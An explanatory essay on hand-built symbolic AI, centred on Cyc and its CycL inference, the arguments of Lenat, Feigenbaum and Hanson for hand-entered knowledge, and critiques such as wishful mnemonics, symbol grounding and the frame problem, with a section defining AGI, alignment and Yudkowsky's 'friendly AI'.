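# Hand-Built Symbolic AI: Could It Reach General Intelligence, and Would It Be Safe?

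## How a hand-built symbolic AI works, and what "friendly AI" means

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. For several decades, some researchers hoped to reach general intelligence by writing those symbols and rules by hand, most famously in Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. People have disagreed about whether such a system could ever become generally intelligent and whether it would be safe if it did. These are separate questions, so someone may expect the project to fail and still think that its success would be a disaster.

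### A worked example in CycL

Cyc has two main parts. The knowledge base is a store of assertions, meaning facts and rules in a formal language, and the inference engine is the program that derives new assertions from the ones already there. The language is CycL, which puts the relation first and the things it relates after it. Cycorp's *Forward inference*, a page of documentation from the company that develops Cyc, starts with one fact about one leaf:

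```
(isa Leaf0037 Leaf)
```

The relation `isa` places a thing in a category, so the line means that the object Leaf0037 is a leaf. Next comes a rule:

```
(implies
  (isa ?LEAF Leaf)
  (colorOfObject ?LEAF GreenColor))
```

The question mark indicates a variable, which can stand for any object. In English, the rule means that if something is a leaf, it is green. Once a person has entered both lines, the engine does the following.

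1. It compares the rule's condition, `(isa ?LEAF Leaf)`, with the stored facts. The fact about Leaf0037 fits, provided that `?LEAF` stands for Leaf0037. Logicians call this kind of matching unification.
2. It puts Leaf0037 in place of `?LEAF` throughout the rule, which now reads: if Leaf0037 is a leaf, Leaf0037 is green.
3. The condition is already in the knowledge base, so the conclusion follows. (From "A" and "A implies B", infer "B": the textbook name is modus ponens.)
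4. It stores the conclusion, `(colorOfObject Leaf0037 GreenColor)`, as a new fact.

A person wrote the first fact and the rule, and the program deduced the last line from them. According to Cycorp's *Glossary*, Cyc records who stated each asserted entry and when, and it records the deduction that produced each deduced entry.

Conclusions can feed further conclusions. Suppose a person had written only that Leaf0037 is an oak leaf, `(isa Leaf0037 OakLeaf)`, and that all oak leaves are leaves, `(genls OakLeaf Leaf)`. The leaf rule no longer matches anything directly. But Cyc also holds a general rule about categories, which Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, give as the definition of `genls`. Without its outer quantifiers it runs:

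```
(implies
  (and (genls ?TYPE1 ?TYPE2)
       (isa ?X ?TYPE1))
  (isa ?X ?TYPE2))
```

The engine substitutes OakLeaf for `?TYPE1`, Leaf for `?TYPE2` and Leaf0037 for `?X`, and infers that Leaf0037 is a leaf. This satisfies the condition of the leaf rule, so the engine also infers that Leaf0037 is green. The same two rules work for every other kind of leaf that anyone adds.

General rules save a lot of writing. Recording in Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take roughly a hundred million separate statements. According to Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Cyc's staff instead connected the system to the Linnaean taxonomy and wrote one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

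The engine can also run a rule backward. In Cycorp's *Backward inference*, a user asks what things are green, `(colorOfObject ?X GreenColor)`. The engine matches this to the leaf rule's conclusion, turns the question into "what things are leaves?", finds Leaf0037 and returns it. The engine reasons this way only when someone asks a question. This matters with a large knowledge base, because a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could yield tens of billions of new conclusions, most of them of no interest.

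The names of terms are there to help people read them. If a programmer replaced `Leaf` with `X51` everywhere, the engine would derive the same conclusions. Within the system, a term's role depends on its connections to other terms. For instance, Cyc's relation `biologicalMother` accepts only an animal in its first position and a female animal in its second, so the software rejects the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number" as ill-formed. A system's ontology is the full set of categories and relations it uses to describe the world.

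Leaves turn brown in autumn, of course. Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default: they hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. Lenat and Marcus show what reasoning from such rules looks like with a longer example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six rules bear on the question:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
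- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- A loved one's accomplishment makes a person happy.
- Happy people smile.

To show that the person is smiling, the engine starts by assuming that the person is not. It combines this assumption with the rules and the facts of the situation, two statements at a time. After about six steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption. Each step is logically sound, but the premises are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof.

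The chain of steps also serves as an explanation that a person can read. Legibility is the degree to which people can tell what a system's internal parts stand for and why it acts as it does, and Cyc is highly legible on examples like these. Formal verification is stricter, because it requires a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated specification. For example, one could try to prove that an inference engine derives only what follows from its premises, but this would not prove that a premise such as "leaves are green" is true.

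Filling the knowledge base by hand means working out what people leave unsaid. Cycorp's ontologists, the staff who write assertions, went through ordinary texts looking for places where the author relied on the reader's common sense. In one of Lenat and Marcus's sentences, a horse goes into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were replaced with "roof", they would know it referred to the barn. The ontologist writes down the knowledge used to tell them apart (horses have heads, barns have roofs) and then generalises it as far as it still holds by default: animals have heads, and anything with a head has only one.

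A fair part of Cyc's working ability sits in program code, which is harder to read than its assertions. A general-purpose theorem prover is too slow to reason over tens of millions of statements. Lenat admits in a footnote that Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that his team quietly switched it off about a decade before 2023. To reason faster, Cyc stores its knowledge in several redundant forms and relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. One works out chains of "is located in" ahead of time, so that checking whether Austin is in the Milky Way takes a single lookup. Another recognises chemical equations that need balancing and calls a routine to balance them. Cyc also needs heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest which step to try next without guaranteeing that it will help.

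### Learned systems, and symbols that machines write

In a learned system, behaviour comes mostly from parameters fitted to data. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) works through a tiny neural network that maps one word to another. It has six input units, two middle layers of three units each and six output units. Every unit connects to all the units in the next layer, which makes 45 connections, each with a numerical weight. At each unit, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum.

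A training procedure, not a person, sets a network's weights, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. Training a network on data in which leaves are green shifts many weights a little, so there is no single line that states the fact and no record of who entered it. Rosenbloom's analysis fits the intuition that the parts inside a network have no fixed meanings. In CycL, the engine matches on the token `Leaf`, even though its spelling is arbitrary, but a label that a researcher writes next to a network's node has no effect on what the network computes. A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind with billions of weights, trained on vast amounts of text. Lenat and Marcus put LLMs and Cyc at opposite poles for this reason.

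A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines a learned component with a symbolic one. For example, a language model can write proofs and a proof checker can test every step.

A symbolic system works on explicit symbols, whoever or whatever wrote them, while a hand-built system gets its knowledge and rules mostly from people. The terms are easy to confuse because for a long time people wrote nearly all the symbols. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, extracted a symbolic knowledge base of 100 million entries from the language model GPT-4.1 for $14,000. Each entry is a triple of subject, relation and object, so "Leaf0037, colour, green" would be one.

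*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers give the model one starting subject, which in the first run was the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and ask for triples about it. The model then picks out the named things among the objects of those triples. Each becomes a new subject, and the process repeats. The first run used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million things in 27 hours, at a cost of $3,500. A later version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), is smaller, with 38.4 million triples, but the system works out which names refer to the same thing as it collects the triples.

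Those prices are very low compared with the roughly 2,000 person-years of work behind Cyc, but the products are not equivalent. A plain triple has no variables, so it can record that one leaf is green but cannot express the leaf rule, and general rules make up almost all of what Cyc's staff wrote. Cyc's staff also checked each axiom before entering it, whereas the triples record what a language model produced when prompted, including its errors. Still, GPTKB shows that an argument about the labour of writing symbols by hand need not apply to symbolic AI in general.

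### GOFAI and the physical symbol system hypothesis

Hand-built symbolic AI is usually called GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", a term the philosopher John Haugeland coined in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he described GOFAI as the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. He said it rested on the idea that intelligence has two ingredients, a lot of factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to reason from it. These roughly correspond to a knowledge base and an inference engine. Haugeland called the approach "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s it was losing its dominance and many younger researchers were moving to neural networks.

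Haugeland used "GOFAI" more narrowly than most people do now. He was interested in AI as a theory of the human mind, so he left out expert systems, the commercial programs that apply a specialist's rules in one narrow field, because they were not meant to explain the mind. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in a draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He argued that GOFAI requires only the claim that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour, not the claim that human thought is computation. He left the question of how people produce such behaviour to psychologists and physiologists. McCarthy's version is the relevant one for the disputes about Cyc, since a machine could be generally intelligent, or dangerous, without resembling a brain.

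In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs, hypothesized that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ..." *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the published lecture, defines a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions made up of symbols, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The definition also requires designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

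"Necessary" means that any system showing general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further to show general intelligence. They used "general intelligent action" to mean action of the same scope as human action, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented the claim as an empirical hypothesis, like the cell doctrine in biology, and said it could be false.

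In the hypothesis, the phrase "can be organised further" leaves open who does the organising, and how. Newell and Simon remark that a physical symbol system strongly resembles any general-purpose computer, and a system whose symbols a machine had written would also satisfy the definition. One can therefore accept the hypothesis and still think that no team of ontologists will ever complete a project like Cyc, although the hypothesis is often read as a promise that such projects would work.

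Neural networks have since weakened the case for both halves of the hypothesis. Rosenbloom argues that the successes of purely symbolic programs are no longer compelling evidence for sufficiency, which now rests only on the fact that a symbol system can carry out any computation, including a neural network's. Necessity is in doubt because neural networks do better on many problems that call for intelligence. He proposes a new definition in which a symbol need only be indivisible and distinct from other symbols, may carry numbers, and need not stand for anything. Under that definition, an ordinary neural network is a symbol system too. This saves the hypothesis, but it then gives no reason to prefer Cyc to a neural network.

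### AGI, alignment and friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) credits the term to Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Researchers still define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on separate mental abilities. Expert surveys have often used the standard of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A system can meet one of these definitions but not the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57 percent on the ability-based scale, with long-term memory among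 its weak points. Such a weakness may or may not stop a system from doing a given job.

None of these definitions covers a system's goals, so the safety dispute needs its own terms. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The question arises only when a system has goals and chooses actions to reach them, so it doesn't apply to a store of facts about leaves.

The term "friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines it as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term is older in this debate than "alignment", which has no entry in the work's long glossary. Yudkowsky stresses that "Friendly" describes outward behaviour, roughly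 what a person would call friendly, and does not prescribe an internal design such as a copy of human friendship instincts.

Alignment and friendliness overlap but are not the same. An AI that faithfully carried out a malicious owner's wishes would be aligned with that owner but unfriendly. Yudkowsky's ideal system does the friendly thing even if all of its programmers have defined friendliness incorrectly. He still wants a real Friendly AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about when it should stop depending on them.

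Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to work from underlying goals rather than a list of commands for every occasion. He imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents but disagree about which side achieves that. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would share the goal of reducing accidents and use evidence to decide which side is safer, so nobody would have to write "drive on the right" into it. Yudkowsky dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being, as a literary device. He thought the aim should be an AI that wants to be friendly, not an unfriendly one under restraint.

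The standard is so demanding because Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve quickly and far beyond the human level, partly through self-modification, meaning changes that a system makes to its own rules, code or goals. He therefore ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he thought such a measure might work for a while but would then fail completely.

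## The case that enough hand-entered knowledge would produce general intelligence

Douglas Lenat was reluctant to write common sense into a machine by hand. He had built programs meant to discover things for themselves, most recently EURISKO, but came to think they stalled because they started out knowing too little. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalls that when he and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project in 1984, they thought it had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

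### Why a program would need common sense before it could learn

Expert systems did well in their own field but failed abruptly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a ten-year-old car with reddish spots as having measles. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) attributed such failures to missing knowledge rather than weak reasoning.

Edward Feigenbaum helped build Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one molecule, with the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allows 42,867,912 candidate structures. The rules of valence cut this to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry reduces the number to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data leave one. From cases like this, Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the Knowledge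 Principle: a system performs a difficult task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task.

The rules in the Dendral example are all about chemistry, so the example doesn't show that a chemistry program needs knowledge of other subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore add the Breadth Hypothesis, which says that in unexpected situations an intelligent problem-solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit might look for a break as if looking for a leak in a pipe, and then try switching the circuit off and on. They concede that they have less hard evidence for this hypothesis.

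*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), which set out the original plan, shows how general knowledge might help a specialised program. In its example, a medical expert system has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only arbitrary labels for these things, so it can't take into account that a patient might lie. Its builders have to add each exception after something goes wrong.

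In Cyc, the person entering the rule would also have to place "asking in an interview" among the existing concepts, as a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating and involves remembering, and each of these has conditions for success. For example, the listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate. The program collects these conditions and negates them, which gives it six ways the medical rule could fail without anyone having to write those exceptions for medicine. These include the patient misunderstanding the question, misremembering the answer or not wanting to tell the truth.

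Lenat thought that learning depends on prior knowledge. People usually take in something new by finding a similar thing they already know and noting the differences, which is why a child might ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. A program that knows very little has almost nothing to compare new things with, so Lenat and Feigenbaum advise anyone building one not to "expect to learn a lot quickly."

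Lenat argued that a program could not get common sense from reading alone, because it would need common sense to read. Readers use it even to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "its" means the horse's or the barn's in a sentence about a wet head or a wet roof. Lenat held that word statistics could not settle such cases. Most of the knowledge a program needed would also never appear in print, because writers leave out what everyone knows. His solution was for people to enter enough knowledge by hand for the program to start reading and learning.

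Human babies seem to learn without hand-entered knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum answer that evolution has already prepared a baby's brain and senses for learning about the world, and that children still take years to learn. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a list of statements, however long, can replace what evolution supplied.

### The plan of 1985

The team would begin with about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. For each article, they would:

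1. Encode what the article states.
2. Move each fact up to the most general category for which it holds.
3. Write down what the author assumed readers already knew, and treat those facts in the same way.
4. Add whatever a reader needs to get from one sentence to the next.
5. Collect questions that a reader should be able to answer, and add any fact or reasoning method that Cyc lacks for answering them.

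The first article was about coke, the fuel left when bituminous coal is heated without air. It didn't mention that half a lump of coke is still coke, or that people wouldn't make coke from coal unless the coke were worth more than the ingredients. The second fact applies to industrial processes in general, so it belongs at that level. Stating facts at a more general level was meant to save work later. After encoding irrigation, the team found that almost all of it was about transporting things, and they then encoded evaporation, clouds and rain quickly.

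Lenat and colleagues expected to have about 10,000 frames by the end of this phase, half of them for very general concepts. A frame is a record for one concept, with slots for its properties. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would then enter the rest of the encyclopedia by copying the closest existing entry and editing it, for instance starting from pewter to add Britannia metal. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They estimated that entering them would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, which implies about 200 working days a year. The whole project would take roughly a decade.

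Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum placed this work in a three-decade programme. First, people would build a large knowledge base by hand. Once it held enough, the system would learn faster by reading and by absorbing databases. When it reached the limits of what humanity knew, it would have to do its own research. They thought the hand-building and reading stages might take about a decade each and end in a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge.

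Lenat and Feigenbaum budgeted about 200 person-years and $50 million for the first stage, which would produce fewer than a million frames. They cite three estimates of how many concepts a person knows. Cyc's was 900,000, based on 30,000 articles at 30 frames each. Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, assumed four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours they allow for that period. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the totals depend on guesses such as 30 frames per article. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledge that counting neurons and synapses gives far larger numbers, and say the way to settle the question is to build the system.

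Cyc's target size changed from a million frames to about a hundred million axioms, the figure given in *Cyc*, an article from 1990. A frame can hold many axioms, so the job had not necessarily grown a hundredfold, but the change makes it hard to say when Cyc was supposed to be large enough. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC*, a midterm report, that the project might conclude within five years. By 1995, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, and Lenat wrote that it was moving toward the point at which it could support reading and learning.

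### How the design was meant to make this feasible

A knowledge base this broad needs an expressive language. Cyc started with frames and slots. A slot normally links only two things, so statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" were awkward to express, as were statements about beliefs and about other statements. The team therefore moved to a richer logic, but general-purpose reasoning in such a logic is extremely slow.

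They got around this by separating the system's knowledge from its methods of reasoning. Cyc's staff write each assertion in CycL, at what they call the epistemological level. The redundant forms and specialised modules make up the heuristic level. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a general theorem prover would have to search for a chain of steps, whereas one of Cyc's modules recognises a quadratic equation and applies the standard formula, which gives 2 and 3. The person who enters the equation does not need to know that this module exists.

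Cyc had only 20 of these modules in 1989. Lenat and Marcus write that the later system offers each problem to all its modules, and the most efficient one that can make progress takes a step. This repeats until the problem is solved or time runs out. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the staff show its chain of reasoning to experts and ask how they avoid such a laborious route. Their answer often becomes another module.

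With this arrangement, Lenat gave up completeness, so a conclusion may follow from the knowledge base without Cyc ever finding it. The modules also seem to conflict with another of Lenat and Feigenbaum's hypotheses, that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated new control structure. Lenat and Feigenbaum could reply that a reasoning method is just one more piece of knowledge, but someone still has to write it, and estimates based on the number of encyclopedia articles do not count that work.

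Contradictions are another problem for a large knowledge base. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so one pair of conflicting entries could in principle ruin the whole knowledge base. Cyc avoids this by dividing its knowledge into microtheories, which are local contexts with their own assumptions that may contradict each other. If someone asks Cyc to name some Jedi, it can list several in the Star Wars context and answer that there are none in the real-world context.

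Microtheories also shorten the entries, because an assertion doesn't have to repeat the assumptions of its context. "You can usually see people's noses" holds in a context that assumes enough light and sighted people. If Cyc carries the statement over to another context, it must also carry over any assumptions the two don't share, which prevents errors in a context of total darkness. When a new assertion seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the ontologist, who can work out where each holds. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023.

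Defaults can still conflict within a single context. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, and most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc builds an argument for each language and chooses the one based on the more specific fact, so it concludes that Fred speaks Basque. Earlier versions of Cyc gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but the team dropped most of those numbers because dozens of people were inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules.

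### Hanson on content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's reasoning in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who rates EURISKO so highly should take seriously Lenat's conclusion from it that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

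Hanson granted that people could object to many of Cyc's choices, including its logic-like language, its reliance on encyclopedia articles and its secrecy. He thought that any project of this size would attract such complaints and that none of the choices was obviously a serious mistake. He cared more that Cyc had collected a larger, broader and better integrated body of knowledge than any other source. If knowledge is nearly as important as Lenat believed, then serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's content, even if they translate it into a different representation.

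Hanson's defence is more modest than Lenat's original case. He thought that Cyc held only a small fraction of human common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. He also found it hard to see how a system that only draws conclusions and asks questions could be very dangerous. The claim that content matters more than architecture doesn't imply that people have to enter the content by hand. For that, Hanson needed a further premise, which he stated in the same debate, that AI systems that can use Cyc should be feasible well before systems that can use ordinary human writing.

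### Explicit knowledge as a partner for language models

By 2023, language models could read and write fluently without a hand-built knowledge base. Near the end of his life, Lenat wrote a paper with Marcus, who describes it in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023* as partly a call to reconcile the symbolic tradition with these models. In the paper, Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that chatbots handle language much better. They now argue that a general AI needs explicit knowledge to be trustworthy. They list 16 requirements, such as explaining an answer down to the source of each fact, revising beliefs when new information arrives, and knowing what one doesn't know.

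Lenat and Marcus proposed several ways to combine Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a language model's output and reject false claims. It could also generate training data consisting of millions of obvious statements that people rarely write down, such as that cats can breathe. A language model could translate English into CycL for Cyc to correct. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked almost right at first glance, but it said that the date touched the object. They thought that such flawed drafts might still save Cyc work.

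Most of this was a proposal. Their most developed example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic that linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases. Statistical analysis produced many candidate links, most of them noise. Cyc then searched for a causal chain behind each one, for example from a mutation through a protein to a disturbance in the bones and early osteoporosis. Some chains implied further symptoms, which researchers could look for in the patient records. The project illustrates well what explicit reasoning can add, although it combined Cyc with statistical analysis and not with a language model.

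### What the argument predicts

Lenat originally predicted that people could come close to entering all of common sense by hand. In the autumn of 1985, an average new article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about one frame for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They wrote that if they could not represent an example of every type of article within a few years, it would be time to rethink the entire project.

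Another prediction is that specialised programs will cope better with surprises once they are connected to Cyc. If they did not, the authors thought Cyc might still be too small. That reply could postpone the test forever unless someone says in advance how much knowledge is enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the figure at 20 to 50 percent of roughly a million pieces of shared knowledge. Beyond a point like this, learning by reading should overtake hand entry, which Lenat expected to begin happening in the mid-1990s.

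Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming but the evidence that their programme could succeed before 2000 only suggestive, so missing that date would not refute the whole argument. The claim that learning cannot start without a hand-built base is more central to it. A system that learned to read well from raw text alone would remove the main reason for entering common sense by hand, even if it turned out to contain a huge amount of knowledge. It would also contradict Hanson's premise that using Cyc is the easier task.

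Hanson's prediction that serious projects will want Cyc's content is harder to test, because Cycorp kept most of it private. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees with Lenat and Marcus that language models are unreliable, and suggests that Cyc's approach may have failed to spread because Cyc was closed. Lack of interest in Cyc is therefore weaker evidence against Hanson than it would be if the whole knowledge base had been public.

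If the 2023 version is right, learned systems will keep falling short on the 16 requirements until they are combined with explicit knowledge and reasoning. A fair test would compare the same language model with and without a knowledge base like Cyc's. If a model improves when it can call a calculator or a proof checker, that supports using symbolic tools, but it doesn't show that people need to enter common-sense facts by hand, such as that animals have heads.

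## The case that no amount of hand-entered knowledge would do so

Lenat expected Cyc to start learning well once its knowledge base was large enough. His critics thought size was not the problem. Some of their objections apply only to knowledge entered by hand, so they don't rule out a symbolic system whose knowledge is discovered by a machine. Others apply to any explicit symbols, no matter who or what writes them.

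### Names that do no work

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then treated the names as evidence of what the parts did. He called these names wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remedy, which was to name a program's main loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it implemented some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the 1976 paper, McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a" links and admitted making such mistakes himself.

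Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2008 about what he called "suggestively named LISP tokens", after the programming language of much early AI. A program might hold that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, and conclude that Socrates is mortal. After McDermott's renaming, the program contains this:

```
(isa G7 G12)
(implies
  (isa ?X G12)
  (isa ?X G40))
```

The engine derives `(isa G7 G40)`. The inference is still valid, but it no longer seems to be about people or death. The reader supplied whatever knowledge of those subjects the first version appeared to contain.

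A defender of Cyc can accept all of this, since the engine never relied on the English names. The fair test is what the system can do after the renaming, and Cyc would still find its six reasons why a patient's answer might be false. A larger knowledge base also narrows what a token could stand for. The lines above fit almost any two categories, but thousands of assertions about what G12s eat, own and fear would fit very few.

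The objection is therefore more useful as a rule for judging claims than as an argument that hand-built or symbolic systems are limited. Mitchell also applies it to neural networks, pointing out that machine "learning" often doesn't carry over to new situations the way human learning would, and that tests named after reading comprehension or language understanding measure something much narrower.

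### Stored answers

Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *Artificial Addition* describes a world where people add by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their experts build calculators by typing in sums one at a time, such as `Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen`, for inputs from zero to one hundred. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator gives an error message, although anyone can see the answer is four hundred.

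A full addition table for zero to one hundred has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. Extending it to one thousand takes about a million entries, and extending it to one million takes about a trillion. School arithmetic needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. To add 27 and 16, a child adds 7 and 6, writes down 3, carries 1, and then adds 1, 2 and 1 to get 43. The same steps work for numbers of any length because a written number has parts that the procedure can use, whereas the token `Seven` has none.

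The experts in the parable propose to improve their calculators by entering more sums, letting the machine learn from watching apples, having it read sums on the Web, imitating evolution, or waiting until computers match the brain. Yudkowsky objects that none of the experts tries to find out what addition is. Lenat's plan for common sense roughly combined two of these proposals, since he meant to enter more facts by hand and then have the machine read the rest.

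Cyc is more than a table of stored answers, however, because its general rules also cover cases that nobody typed in. Yudkowsky could answer that the rules themselves are stored answers. Cyc can apply "animals have heads" to a new animal, but a person had to notice that animals have heads and enter the rule.

Whether this is fatal depends on how much common sense resembles addition. If a short procedure generates most of it, typing in the results is hopeless, but if it is mostly a long list of facts about one particular world, there may be no such procedure to find, and Lenat's plan looks more reasonable. Yudkowsky's parable can't settle which is true, because he chose a subject that has a short procedure.

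The objection applies to any store of ready-made answers, including one that a program has extracted from a language model, but not to a symbolic program that could work out new rules for itself. Yudkowsky also concluded that clever ways around one's own ignorance don't work, and this has held up less well. One of the experts he mocks wants to train neural networks to add without anyone understanding how they do it, and researchers have since trained language models to do many things in much the same way.

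### Symbols defined only by other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters. A codebreaker might manage it using a first language and experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have neither, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in this position. In Cyc, the definition of `Leaf` leads only to other terms, with no connection to actual leaves.

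Symbolic researchers usually replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way, for instance through a camera. Harnad answered that making this connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition, because a system that could already pick out what each word refers to would hardly need the dictionary. Even recognizing a horse is hard, since it casts a different shape on the eye from every angle, and those shapes blend into those of mules and donkeys.

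Harnad proposed a hybrid system that would keep analogue copies of what its senses receive, which would let it judge how alike two horses look. It would then learn filters that keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them, and the symbol "horse" would name whatever the filter picks out. Once the system can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from a description alone. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the filters.

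His objection counts against purely symbolic systems, whoever wrote the symbols, but not against systems whose symbols rest on a learned component. How much it matters for general intelligence is less clear now than in 1990, because a language model trained only on text can answer difficult questions about horses without ever having seen one. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because they have no direct access to the world.

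If they are right, a system can get a long way on symbols that people have grounded. Cyc's defenders could then say the same for Cyc, since the ontologists who entered its knowledge about leaves have seen leaves. But a robot would still have to connect its symbol for a cup to the cup on the table. Another difficulty, noted in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), is that researchers have had no shared criteria for deciding when a system has solved the grounding problem.

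### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the frame problem in 1969 while trying to prove in logic that a person could look up a telephone number, dial it and get into a conversation. They couldn't complete the proof until they added the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. Object A is red and is in the house. A robot has two rules:

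- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

The robot paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. We can deduce that A is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious repair is to add two more rules, which logicians call frame axioms: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position.

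With M actions and N properties, the programmer needs almost M × N frame axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. For example, 100 actions and 1,000 properties make 100,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes five properties, the other 99,500 pairs each need their own axiom.

A single default would be much shorter to write: an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this default because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Once the robot has concluded that A kept its colour when it moved, learning that A landed in a pot of paint cannot cancel that conclusion.

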